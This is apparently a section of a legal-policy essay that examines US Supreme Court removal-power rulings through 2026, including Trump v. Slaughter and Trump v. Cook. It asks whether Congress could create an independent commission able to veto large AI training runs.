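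Under this test, a compute commission could have admitted that inspections, shutdowns and fines were executive acts and still have defended its members' protection. It would have had a good case when regulating private companies, since a president can perform the duties of the office without deciding which company trains a model. Its case would have been much weaker if it had refused the army a training run in wartime, because the president is also commander in chief. The test would therefore have helped the commission least with government runs, which escape a check most easily. Commissioners would also have made policy and been principal officers, who answer directly to the president. The Court had relied on the fact that Morrison was not a principal officer and did not make policy.

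Justice Scalia dissented alone. The National Constitution Center's *Morrison v. Olson* quotes his argument that the Constitution gives the president "all of the executive power", not just some of it. This argument is the core of unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control everyone who uses executive power. The majority replied that Scalia's rule would apply to tens of thousands of officeholders and that the constitutional text did not support so broad a rule.

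The *Morrison* majority also conceded in a footnote that the FTC's powers would now be considered executive, at least to some degree. This did not threaten the commissioners' protection in 1988, because the Court had just held that classifying an official's powers as executive did not decide whether Congress could limit the president's power to remove that official. Once later justices made that classification decisive again, they could cite *Morrison* as proof that *Humphrey's Executor* had misdescribed the FTC.

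### Two layers and a single director

The Supreme Court began to narrow removal protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress had created a five-member board to inspect and discipline auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, appointed the board's members and could remove them only on narrow grounds. Everyone in the case assumed that the SEC's own commissioners also had for-cause protection, although their statute does not mention it. A president who objected to the board's work therefore could not fire its members, or fire the commissioners for keeping them on.

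The Court held, by five votes to four, that two layers of protection from removal left the president unable to answer for what the board did. Chief Justice Roberts did not question the single layer that *Humphrey's Executor* had allowed. A compute commission with its own protected members would still have been lawful, but a protected licensing board inside a protected agency, such as an AI board appointed by the FTC, would not. The Court cancelled the board members' protection but let the board keep its powers.

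*Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) concerned an agency led by a single director. Congress had created the bureau after the 2008 financial crisis to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending. It gave the director a five-year term, the usual three-cause protection from removal, and funding from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget. A California law firm refused to give the bureau documents it had demanded for an investigation, arguing that the director's protection was unconstitutional. The Court agreed by five votes to four. It held that the president can generally remove executive officers at will, and it recognised only two exceptions. The first, which the Congressional Research Service traces to *Humphrey's Executor*, covers multi-member expert agencies without substantial executive power. The second comes mainly from *Morrison* and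 covers inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role.

For anyone designing an AI regulator in 2020, the case seemed to settle the choice between one head and several, because a single protected director was no longer possible, while a commission could still invoke *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts also gave two reasons for treating commissions more leniently. Commissioners check one another, whereas a protected director can act alone. Staggered terms also give each president some appointments, but a president might serve four years without choosing a director who has a five-year term. In a part of the opinion that two other justices joined, Roberts suggested that Congress could respond by turning the bureau into a multi-member agency.

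Justice Kagan, in dissent, argued that this reasoning was backwards, because a president can supervise one person more easily than a group. Supporters of a compute commission would share her premise, since they want a body that a president finds hard to direct. The wording of the exception was a problem for them. A compute commission would qualify if the exception covered any agency built like the FTC. It almost certainly would not if the exception covered only agencies as weak as the Court had imagined the FTC to be in 1935, because the commission could refuse permits, enter data centres and impose fines. The Court encouraged the narrower reading by adding that its old description of the FTC as non-executive had not held up.

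*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) concerned the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy much of America's mortgage debt. A single director ran the agency, and the president could remove the director only "for cause". Shareholders challenged this protection after the agency agreed to send nearly all the companies' profits to the Treasury. The agency's defenders replied that it had far less power than the consumer bureau and dealt with only a few companies. The Court held that the breadth of an agency's authority does not determine whether its director can be protected, and that even a modest restriction on removal can be invalid. Under this ruling, the single director of an AI agency could not have kept protection merely because only a few developers ever needed a permit.

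The shareholders gained little from their victory. The agency's directors had taken office lawfully, so their decisions stood unless the shareholders could show that the directors' protection from removal had harmed them. The Court suggested that they might show this if, for instance, a president had publicly said that he would fire the director if the statute allowed it. A developer refused a training permit would have faced the same burden, and might have proved the commissioners' protection invalid without getting the permit.

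In all three cases the agency survived and lost only its insulation from the president. For a compute veto, this would be the worst way to lose in court, because the licensing power would remain and the president would gain the control over it that Congress had tried to keep from him.

Lower courts nevertheless kept upholding commissioners' protection for a while. In *Consumers' Research v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld the safety agency's protection because its structure resembled the FTC's, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. At the end of 2024, Congress could still have created a five-member compute commission with for-cause removal and expected most judges to follow *Humphrey's Executor*.

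### The firings of 2025

President Trump tested that expectation within a week of returning to office. His administration argued that the removal statutes were unconstitutional and dismissed dozens of protected officials, and members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service. The most important orders came in cases involving four agencies. The table shows when in 2025 the president fired members of each agency, a district court ordered their return and the Supreme Court suspended that order.

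| Agency | Members fired | Fired | Ordered back | Order suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) | Gwynne Wilcox | 27 January | 6 March | 22 May |
| Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) | Cathy Harris | 10 February | 4 March | 22 May |
| FTC | Rebecca Slaughter, Alvaro Bedoya | 18 March | 17 July (Slaughter only) | 22 September |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric, Richard Trumka Jr. | 8–9 May | 13 June | 23 July |

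Wilcox's board handles disputes between employers and unions. Her case and Harris's were the first to reach the Supreme Court. District judges, still bound by *Humphrey's Executor*, had reinstated both women. A panel of three appeals judges suspended the reinstatements on 28 March, and the full appeals court restored them by seven votes to four on 7 April. Two days later, ten weeks after Wilcox first lost her seat, Chief Justice Roberts suspended them again while the justices considered the matter.

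A court deciding whether to suspend a ruling during an appeal asks which side is likely to win and which side would suffer more from the wait. In *Trump v. Wilcox*, six justices found for the government on both points. They thought the government was likely to show that the two boards exercise considerable executive power, but they did not finally decide whether either board fell within an exception. They also distinguished the Federal Reserve from the two boards.

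The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) quotes the Court majority's view that the government risks more harm when a dismissed officer keeps using executive power than a wrongly dismissed officer does when she is kept from her duties. The majority also wanted to spare the agencies the disruption of repeated removals and reinstatements.

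The result of that comparison depends on whose losses count. One official's wish to return to work weighs little against a president's claim to control the executive branch. Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the important interest belonged to Congress, which had decided that members should serve out their terms, and to the public they were meant to serve, rather than to the official. Her objection is especially strong for a compute veto. If a president fires commissioners to approve an ally's run or shut out a rival, the people most at risk are not parties to the lawsuit, and awarding the commissioners back pay does nothing for them.

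Kagan also complained that the *Wilcox* order let the president overrule *Humphrey's Executor* "by fiat" until the Court reviewed it. The majority had not overruled the 1935 decision, so district judges still had to treat it as law. Then, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Court suspended the reinstatement of the three CPSC members, who had been back at work for less than six weeks. It said that *Wilcox* squarely controlled the case, and that interim orders do not settle the law but should guide lower courts in similar disputes. A judge could now believe that a firing was illegal under binding precedent and still have to let it take effect, so the precedent gave dismissed commissioners almost no practical protection.

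The FTC case was the hardest to reconcile with that precedent, because Humphrey had sat on the same commission under the same removal clause. When President Trump took office, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. As the Supreme Court later recounted, he named a new chair on his first day, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, leaving two members from each party. Republicans would have gained a majority once the Senate confirmed Khan's successor. By firing Slaughter and Bedoya in March, the president gained control without waiting for a confirmation and removed the last Democrats from the commission. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and cited Article II instead of any of the three statutory causes.

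A district judge declared Slaughter's removal unlawful in July and barred officials from interfering with her work. The appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. It reasoned that the government had no chance of winning because the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld the same protection in *Humphrey's Executor* ninety years earlier and had repeatedly declined to overrule that decision. On 22 September the Supreme Court suspended the ruling without giving reasons. It also took the case before the appeals court could decide it and asked both sides to argue whether *Humphrey's Executor* should be overruled.

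The time that dismissed members lose in this way is hard to restore, because a fixed term keeps running while its holder is in court. Boyle's term ended in October 2025, before the Supreme Court had settled the law. Bedoya had dropped out of his lawsuit in June, when he resigned because he could no longer afford to go without an income. The FTC Act bars commissioners from taking any other job, so a dismissed member who claims to still hold the office may have to live on savings until the case ends. Delay is easier for a president, because the agency works without the dismissed members' votes in the meantime.

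The Supreme Court heard argument in Slaughter's case on 8 December 2025, 265 days after her dismissal. In that time, a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips could have completed one training run of 10^26 operations and most of another.

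## Would Trump v. Slaughter apply to a commission that licenses AI training?

*Trump v. Slaughter* would almost certainly apply to a commission that could refuse a private company permission to train a model. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from at-will removal. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, did not discuss licensing as such, and nobody has litigated over an AI commission because none exists. But under his test, few designs for such a commission could include removal protection, and most of those that might are too weak to hold a compute veto.

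### How the Court decided that the FTC is executive

The majority read the Constitution and early American practice as giving all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss at will the officers who use it. Whether Congress can protect a commissioner from dismissal therefore depends on whether the commission uses executive power. Roberts did not consider the FTC a close case, and on pages 25 to 27 of the opinion he identified three of its powers as executive. The FTC makes rules with the force of law, such as those on what a company must disclose before it buys another. It investigates businesses and decides cases against them in-house, and it can make a company obey an order, under threat of a fine, before any court has heard the dispute. It also sues in federal court for the United States and chooses what to ask for. One such suit, against Amazon, ended in a $2.5 billion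 judgment in September 2025.

Roberts wrote more generally on page 22 that an agency that "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". He was mocking the "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" labels the Court used to protect the FTC in 1935. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court declined to define executive power fully, and offers Roberts's sentence as a guide.

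Under the new test, any amount of executive power is enough to end a commission's protection against removal. Since 2020 the Court had described an exception for expert commissions without "substantial" executive power, and a regulator with limited powers could hope to qualify. Roberts wrote that all that remains of *Humphrey's Executor* is room for an agency with "no part of the executive power". On that wording, a commission with only one of the FTC's three powers would still lose its protection. Having several members, staggered terms or a partisan-balance rule would not change the result, since the FTC had all of these.

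### The four powers behind a compute veto

| Power of the commission | Nearest FTC power | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Setting or changing the threshold | Making binding rules | Direct |
| Granting or refusing a permit | Deciding cases in-house | Close, but the Court did not discuss it |
| Fining a developer | Enforcing orders with penalties | Direct |
| Seeking an injunction against a run | Suing for the United States | Direct |

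Congress could avoid the first problem by writing the threshold into the statute, say at 10^26 operations. The number would then become outdated, and only Congress could update it. Fixing the threshold by statute would not help the commission, because its other three powers would still make it executive.

Applying the ruling to permits takes more argument. Under a consent rule, the commission's lawyers could say that the statute bans large runs and the commission only lifts the ban for some applicants, so it never acts "against" anyone. This argument is weak because the commission has to judge whether a safety case meets the statutory standard, and Roberts relied on *Bowsher*, which treats that kind of judgment as executing the law. A developer that has already bought the chips would also see little difference between a refusal and an order to stop. Under an objection rule, the lawyers couldn't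 make that argument, because the commission would have to act against a particular company's run to block it.

The other opinions in the case also suggest that the ruling would apply to a licensing commission. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, gave the Federal Communications Commission's exclusive authority to grant broadcast licences as an example of the broad powers that presidents would now control. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) among the agencies likely to become purely executive. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) reported in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, published on the day of the ruling, that critics had drawn the same conclusion about the NRC. Gorsuch's example is better evidence than Sotomayor's, because a dissenter has some reason to stress how far a decision reaches, but neither example is a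 holding about licences.

A compute commission might also have to go to court to collect a large penalty. Gorsuch pointed out that the Court has begun to ask whether agencies' in-house proceedings respect the right to an independent judge and a jury, most notably in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). If the commission had to sue, it would be using the third of the FTC's executive powers instead of the second, and it would be no more independent.

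### A commission that must ask a judge

A more cautious Congress might require the commission to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a training run. The judge, who has life tenure, would rule independently of the president, but the president could still control whether the commission went to court, because Roberts placed the discretion to seek relief from a court at the very core of executive authority.

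Under a compute veto, a president could then help an ally more easily than block a rival. To block a rival's training run, the president would have to convince a judge that the law justified it, which is a real obstacle. But the president could help an ally just by making sure that the commission never sued, because judges cannot stop a run unless someone asks them to.

### A commission that only investigates and reports

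This design has the best chance of keeping for-cause removal. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. He also cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Court contrasted the power to sue with powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress legislate.

But elsewhere in the opinion he treated investigation as executive, both when he described how the FTC checks that businesses comply with the law and when he rejected the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor*. The passages are consistent if the classification depends on the investigation's purpose, though the Court did not say that it does. Finding facts for Congress would then be legislative help, while checking whether a company has obeyed the law would be execution. Sotomayor evidently thought the ruling could reach investigative agencies, since her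 list of affected agencies includes the Chemical Safety Board, whose task is to investigate chemical disasters.

An AI body that only counted chips, studied developers' reports and told Congress what it found would have a reasonable claim to protection from removal. The claim would weaken if the body could also compel access to data centres or punish companies for false logs, powers it would need against a developer that was hiding something. Either way, it would not hold a compute veto. It would be useful for finding training runs for which nobody had sought a licence, but Congress would have to act on them.

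### A commission that can refuse the government's own runs

Trump v. Slaughter would probably apply even to a commission that controls only the government's own training runs. The formula on page 22 concerns mandates against private parties, but Roberts's broader principle is that anyone who exercises the president's power must be removable by the president. An official who can forbid the Defense Department to train a model controls part of the executive branch directly. If the president cannot dismiss that official, the conflict with presidential control is greater than it was at the FTC.

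The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) decides federal employees' appeals, so its orders mostly bind the government rather than private parties. A federal appeals court nevertheless held in December 2025 that members of the MSPB and the National Labor Relations Board use the kind of executive power that makes for-cause removal protection invalid, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025). The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court refused to hear the dismissed MSPB member's appeal, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports. That refusal leaves the ruling in force but does not endorse its reasoning.

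A veto over military training runs would be even harder to defend, because even the dissenters might not vote for the commission. Sotomayor wrote in a footnote that nothing in *Humphrey's Executor* would prevent the Court from stepping in if Congress kept the president from carrying out constitutional functions in areas like war or foreign affairs. A commission that refused to let the army train a model during a war would invite that argument. The three dissenters would have less reason to object to a veto over a civilian department's run, but three votes would not be enough to uphold it.

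### Could protected inferior officers decide on permits?

The Supreme Court has long let Congress restrict the removal of inferior officers, whose work a principal officer supervises. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), it upheld a restriction that protected a naval cadet engineer whom the Navy had tried to discharge to save money. In *Slaughter*, Roberts neither cited nor overruled *Perkins*.

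Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, argues that the decision should be read to cover only principal officers. *Humphrey's Executor*, the precedent the Court had agreed to reconsider, was about principal officers, and Gorsuch described the holding in those terms. But Roberts wrote mostly of the president's "subordinates", a word that could include a border patrol agent. In several earlier removal cases, the Court said that it was not threatening the civil service or that inferior officers were a separate matter. Bednar finds no such assurance in *Slaughter* and expects the government to take advantage of the omission.

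Within weeks, the government argued that *Slaughter* had confirmed its right to fire Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, whom it had dismissed in February 2025. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) calls *Comans v. Executive Office of the President* the first case to consider the question after the Supreme Court's decision. Judge Michael Nachmanoff, of a federal district court in Virginia, ruled that *Perkins* is still binding precedent and that Comans's protection did not impede the president in performing his constitutional duties.

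*Comans* gives a compute panel only limited support. Nachmanoff doubted that Comans was an officer at all, although she supervised about 450 people and administered a budget of roughly $45 billion. She made no rules, decided no disputes and enforced no law against private parties. Officials who decided on training permits would do at least some of these things. The government also argues that *Perkins* protects only inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority, a phrase from *Seila Law*. If the Supreme Court agreed, *Perkins* would probably not protect officials who judge how much danger the country should tolerate.

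Immigration judges are a closer comparison because they decide individual cases inside a cabinet department. In March 2026, in a case brought by two of them, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, the Merit Systems Protection Board held that the attorney general can fire immigration judges and other inferior officers without restriction (Bloomberg Government, *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing*, 2026). The Federal Circuit agreed on 17 June to hear their appeal before its full bench, and CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported in August that it would take up the case in the fall. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reported on 4 December that a judge had let a separate challenge go ahead. Baker and colleagues expect the question to reach the Supreme Court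 soon.

Even if the courts clearly upheld *Perkins*, a compute panel would have limited independence. Baker and colleagues defend the precedent because a principal officer can override an inferior officer's decisions, so the president keeps control through the chain of command. If a panel of inferior officers protected from removal refused to license a training run by the president's ally, a cabinet secretary could reverse the decision, and the president could fire a secretary who declined to do so. If Congress made the panel's decisions final, its members would probably count as principal officers and lose their protection under *Slaughter*.

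The protection would still make interference more visible. A secretary would have to overrule the panel, and perhaps explain why, instead of quietly replacing its members with more agreeable ones. This would help against favouritism only if somebody outside the department saw the decision.

Dismissed panel members might also struggle to enforce their rights. Federal employees must usually challenge a dismissal before the MSPB before going to court, and the president can now fire the MSPB's members. Comans went to the MSPB first, where the government argued that the board had no jurisdiction over a dismissal under Article II. When she then sued in federal court, the government argued that the board did have jurisdiction. Nachmanoff let her suit proceed because the government had relied on the Constitution rather than the civil service statute, which gives the MSPB its jurisdiction. If the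 government relied on the statute in a future dismissal, it could send the official to the MSPB, which has already accepted its Article II theory.

### The questions the Court reserved

On pages 27 and 28, Roberts set out what the decision does not settle. Justice Thomas did not join this part, so it has the support of five justices. *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means*, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, takes his refusal to join as a sign that at least one member of the majority would not keep even these exceptions.

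Some bodies that Congress creates or charters have no governmental power. Roberts's examples include the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University. This might matter for a private body that sets AI standards, but a body that can forbid a training run plainly has governmental power.

Roberts also left open whether Congress may protect officials from removal if they perform functions that people outside the executive branch have traditionally handled. His one example was the Federal Reserve, whose exception rests on the early national banks. The Court gives special weight to what the first Congresses and presidents did. Licensing computation has no precedent from that period, so an AI commission would need an analogy. But a new regulator that decides what private companies may build looks much more like the FTC than like an early national bank.

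The third reservation concerns non-Article III courts, such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, which Congress set up outside the ordinary judiciary and whose judges lack life tenure. The government itself accepted that these courts raise different questions. A drafter might try to exploit this by splitting the compute veto. A regulator whom the president can dismiss would decide on permits, and a separate tribunal with members protected from dismissal would hear developers' appeals.

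Such a tribunal would resemble a court more than a commission does, and the Court has not ruled it out. But Roberts classed the FTC's in-house adjudication as executive, which counts against the idea. The only judges outside the ordinary judiciary whose protection he explained were justices of the peace in the District of Columbia. He said Congress could protect them because they used the District's judicial power and not the president's, and that reason would not cover a national AI tribunal. The appeals court's ruling on the MSPB and the labor board also counts against the tribunal, because both bodies spend most of their time deciding cases.

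The tribunal would also hear appeals only from rejected applicants. It could review a denial made for political reasons, but not an undeserved permit given to a president's ally, unless Congress also let competitors or a public advocate challenge approvals.

Sotomayor complained that the majority refused to explain its theory's consequences or limits. She asked why the Tax Court's judges might keep their protection from removal if adjudication by an agency is an exercise of executive power. She also asked how courts should treat boards that mostly decide cases but have a few other functions, and whether an old institution that earns an exception through its history keeps it when Congress gives it new powers. She predicted chaos, and Roberts replied that the old rule was no clearer, listing five readings of *Humphrey's Executor* that judges and lawyers had proposed.

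He had a point about the old rule, but her questions remain unanswered, and an unusual design for an AI body would depend on the answers. In practice, the uncertainty favors the president, who can dismiss members first and argue about the exception later, as happened in 2025. A compute commission would need its members in office on the day an application arrived.

Sunstein, who favours an independent AI commission in principle, wrote in September 2026 that it is "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress has the constitutional authority to create one. He thinks the commission should be able to make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders, and that it might also grant licences. Rulemaking and penalties are among the powers that made the FTC executive, and emergency orders to companies are almost certainly executive too. So Congress could probably create an independent commission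 only if it fell within the reserved exceptions or had far fewer powers than he wants.

### Who would hold the veto if the protection fell?

Congress might pass the statute with for-cause removal anyway. If a court then struck down the removal clause, it would have to decide whether the rest of the statute survives, a question called severability. Roberts noted in a footnote that the Court's practice is to sever only the removal clause, as it did in *Seila Law*, so the president would gain control of the veto.

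Sotomayor objected that Congress would never have created many of these agencies without independence. Roberts answered that this could matter only when a court decides on severability. A compute statute could therefore state that the veto lapses if the commissioners lose their protection from removal. Every developer could then train at any scale, which may be dangerous, but no president could use the veto to keep an exclusive lead. Without such a clause, judges would have to guess what Congress preferred, and they usually preserve the agency.

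Gorsuch's concurrence addresses this same transfer of power. He agreed that presidents must control executive officers, but argued that Congress had also given the independent agencies broad legislative and judicial powers, apparently assuming that presidents could not easily reach them. The agencies kept those powers when their members lost protection from removal. Gorsuch worried that a business out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation only to face a new rule from a second agency and a prosecution under a third. He recalled the chair of the Federal Communications Commission warning broadcasters over a comedian's remarks in 2025 that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". A compute veto would add a severe penalty to these powers, since an AI developer that cannot train its next model may not stay competitive for long.

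He also thought that Congress would find it hard to take such powers back. A simple majority in each house can pass a law that delegates power, if the president signs it. But a president who likes having the power will veto its repeal, and overriding that veto takes two-thirds of each house. Congress therefore cannot safely plan to give a commission a compute veto and repeal it if the courts do not protect the commission.

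Gorsuch wants the courts to narrow the delegated powers instead. They could insist that Congress alone make the laws that govern private conduct, require clear authority before an agency claims extraordinary power, and send disputes over private rights to independent judges and juries. No other justice joined him. Torti (2026), in *Justice Gorsuch’s Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress*, wants Congress to assert its own authority over the bureaucracy instead.

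If the Court followed Gorsuch, a statute that merely told the commission to approve "acceptably safe" runs would clearly be vulnerable to challenge. A statute that specified the threshold, the tests a developer must pass and the grounds for refusal would be less vulnerable. It would also leave a president who had captured the commission less discretion to abuse, but it would be rigid in a field where tests and thresholds quickly become outdated.

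Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss members of the commission only for cause, as a political substitute for legal protection. He concedes that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it could still be important. It would deter a president who cares about being seen to break it, but would do little to stop one who expects to gain an exclusive lead in AI by breaking it. A successor who had not made the same promise could dismiss members without cause and without going back on their word.

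## Could an AI commission use the Federal Reserve's exception?

An AI commission almost certainly could not use the Federal Reserve's exception. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court also ruled in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors from at-will removal. The Congressional Research Service describes this as the only exception, for now, to *Slaughter*'s general rule. The Court based the exception on a tradition of independent national banks that began during the Revolutionary War, and a compute regulator has no such history. But the reasoning has gaps, and a drafter might try to use one of them to justify protecting an AI commission. The opinion also explains how for-cause removal works where it is still lawful.

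### An attempted firing over two mortgages

Lisa Cook joined the Federal Reserve's board in 2022, and her term runs to 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. In June 2021 Cook took out a $203,000 mortgage on a property in Michigan, and two weeks later a $540,000 mortgage on one in Georgia. According to Pulte, she claimed both as her principal residence. Lenders often charge less for a mortgage on a principal residence, so a knowingly false claim can be a crime. Cook denies committing fraud.

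Less than half an hour after Pulte's post, President Trump demanded her resignation. On 25 August he wrote to dismiss her, citing "deceitful and potentially criminal conduct" that showed at least gross negligence. No president had tried to fire a governor in the central bank's 111-year history. The accusation came from an official whom the president has been able to fire at will since *Collins*. An AI commissioner would be vulnerable to the same kind of accusation, because presidents control many agencies that hold personal records.

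Cook sued three days later. On 9 September a district judge ordered the Federal Reserve to let her keep working. The judge thought that "cause" covered only conduct in office, and that constitutional due process entitled her to notice and a hearing. An appeals court voted two to one not to suspend the order, relying on due process alone. The Supreme Court left the order in force while it considered the case, and on 29 June 2026 it rejected the government's request to suspend the order, five to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority, joined by Justice Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*.

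Cook therefore kept her vote for the ten months between the president's letter and the ruling, while the Court kept Slaughter and Wilcox out of office. A dismissed AI commissioner who kept her seat that long could still vote on a run the president wanted.

### What "for cause" gives a governor

Under the Federal Reserve Act, a governor serves a full term "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". The government argued that these words let the president alone decide what counts as cause, though it conceded that a court could step in if he gave none. Roberts replied that a court cannot tell whether a president has given a cause without first interpreting what "cause" means. He also found that judges had reviewed such removals for centuries, citing an English case from 1615.

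The government argued that "cause" covers any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, except a mere policy disagreement. Cook wanted to limit it to inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, and ineligibility for the office. The Supreme Court rejected both readings and required a "substantial threshold", which it did not fully define. A judge should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The main question is whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit for the office or only that the president wants someone "more congenial". Roberts feared that otherwise any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, and that governors would know this when they voted.

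This test would suit an AI commission well. If a president dismissed a commissioner over an old tax error a week after she refused an ally's training run, a judge could take the timing into account. But Roberts derived the threshold from the Federal Reserve's "unique historical status and role", so an AI statute that used the words "for cause" might not give commissioners the same protection. Justice Thomas pointed out in dissent that the Court in *Collins* had treated "for cause" as weaker than the usual three-cause formula. A drafter would therefore do better to define the causes in the statute.

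The majority ruled more narrowly that the president had not let Cook answer the charge. In 1901 and again in *Shurtleff*, the Court had written that notice and a hearing are essential before an officer with a fixed term is removed. Roberts assumed that Congress knew this rule when it passed the Federal Reserve Act in 1913. A governor must receive some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. An exchange of letters can be enough. The government suggested that the president's demand on social media had given Cook notice, but the post neither stated the charge clearly nor invited a reply. Thomas objected that the Court's earlier statements were asides in cases the officers had lost, and that Congress writes a hearing into the statute when it wants one. An AI statute could avoid that dispute by specifying the removal procedure.

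Finally, the Court held that a judge may keep a governor in office during the lawsuit. The government and Thomas thought that a wrongly dismissed governor could at most receive back pay later. Roberts answered that the old courts of equity would not finally decide who held an office, but they did protect the person already in it until another court ruled. Without such orders, a president could exclude a governor for as long as the case lasted, even without cause. The Congressional Research Service thinks this part of the ruling clarifies what judges can do for other dismissed officials. However, it helps only officials who are likely to win their cases, and few commissioners with regulatory powers are likely to win after *Slaughter*.

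### The second attempt to remove Cook

The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations are true or, if true, would be cause for removal. The record did not include the mortgage documents. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* noted that a president who proceeds more carefully could still fire a governor, and reported that Trump promised to act immediately.

In August 2026 the White House told Cook that Trump was considering firing her again over the same allegations, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. In October it set up a three-member "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there was cause. President Taft had convened a committee of the same name before deciding whether to fire two customs appraisers, and Roberts had mentioned it as an example of more process than the law requires. The new committee consists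 of Trump's chief economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary, and the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, whom he also appointed. Cook's lawyers called it "demonstrably biased", according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026).

The committee first demanded her appearance on 6 November and warned that it might hold her absence against her. On 17 November she declined to attend a hearing planned for December, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). If the president dismisses her again, judges may have to decide whether a hearing before his own appointees is sufficient. It may be, because the Supreme Court required so little procedure. Cook's stronger protection is the substantial threshold for cause, which no court has yet applied to the facts. But the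 procedural ruling has given her time, and in mid-November she was still a governor, almost 15 months after the first letter.

### From a "quasi-private" body to a founding tradition

The Court had signalled the exception a year earlier, in its *Wilcox* order of May 2025. The majority denied that its reasoning threatened the Federal Reserve, which it called a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) also quotes Justice Kagan's reply that the Fed's independence has "the same constitutional and analytic foundations" as that of the other agencies.

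The *Wilcox* sentence gave two reasons for the exception, the Federal Reserve's "quasi-private" structure and its historical predecessors. The description of its structure is only partly accurate. Commercial banks own the 12 regional Reserve Banks, whose representatives help set interest rates, but the president appoints the governors, who sit on a federal board. In *Cook*, the constitutional argument depends on the historical predecessors. "Quasi-private" appears only in Kavanaugh's concurrence, where he quotes the government's lawyer. Roberts rejected such labels in *Slaughter* the same day, so using the word in *Cook* would have been awkward for him.

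Roberts begins his history with the Continental Congress, which printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. To restore its credit, Congress chartered the Bank of North America, whose directors answered only to private stockholders. The First Congress created the First Bank on similar lines in 1791. Alexander Hamilton had warned that if the government directed the bank, the mere suspicion of political manipulation would destroy confidence in it. Congress chartered the Second Bank in 1816, and private stockholders chose 20 of its 25 directors. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832. Roberts partly blames the veto for the financial panics that followed, up to the one in 1907 that led Congress to create the Federal Reserve. He concludes from this history that monetary policy should be free of political interference.

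Thomas thought the Federal Reserve was not comparable to the early banks, which provided banking services to the government but held no governmental power, whereas the Federal Reserve's board makes binding rules and punishes people who break them. The Federal Reserve's designers modelled it on European central banks, especially Germany's Reichsbank, and President Wilson insisted on adding a government board to control it. Roberts replied that the early banks also had a regulating influence on the economy, and that a central bank need not stay "trapped in amber" while the economy grows.

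Justice Barrett objected mainly that the Court should not have decided the question, since the government had not challenged the governors' protection. She also saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Citing Justice Sotomayor's dissent in that case, she asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it, and whether it might support further exceptions, but the majority did not answer.

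On the Court that decided these cases, only Roberts and Kavanaugh joined both majorities. The three *Slaughter* dissenters would let Congress protect many more agencies, so a commission seeking a new exception would most plausibly need their votes plus those of Roberts and Kavanaugh. Kavanaugh gave two reasons for the Federal Reserve's exception, the long practice of central bank independence and the danger of unsettling the world economy. Neither applies to a new AI commission, because it would have no history and losing its protection would not cause a financial crisis.

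### Copying the Federal Reserve's structure and funding

Congress could create regional computing authorities owned by data centre operators, under a national board funded by fees, whose members would serve 14-year terms. A committee drawn from both levels would decide on permits, much as Federal Reserve governors and regional bank representatives set interest rates together on the Federal Open Market Committee. The commission's lawyers could point out that Roberts mentioned the Federal Reserve's independent budget and its privately owned parts. They could add that the exception's boundaries are still unclear, as the law firm Paul Weiss observes.

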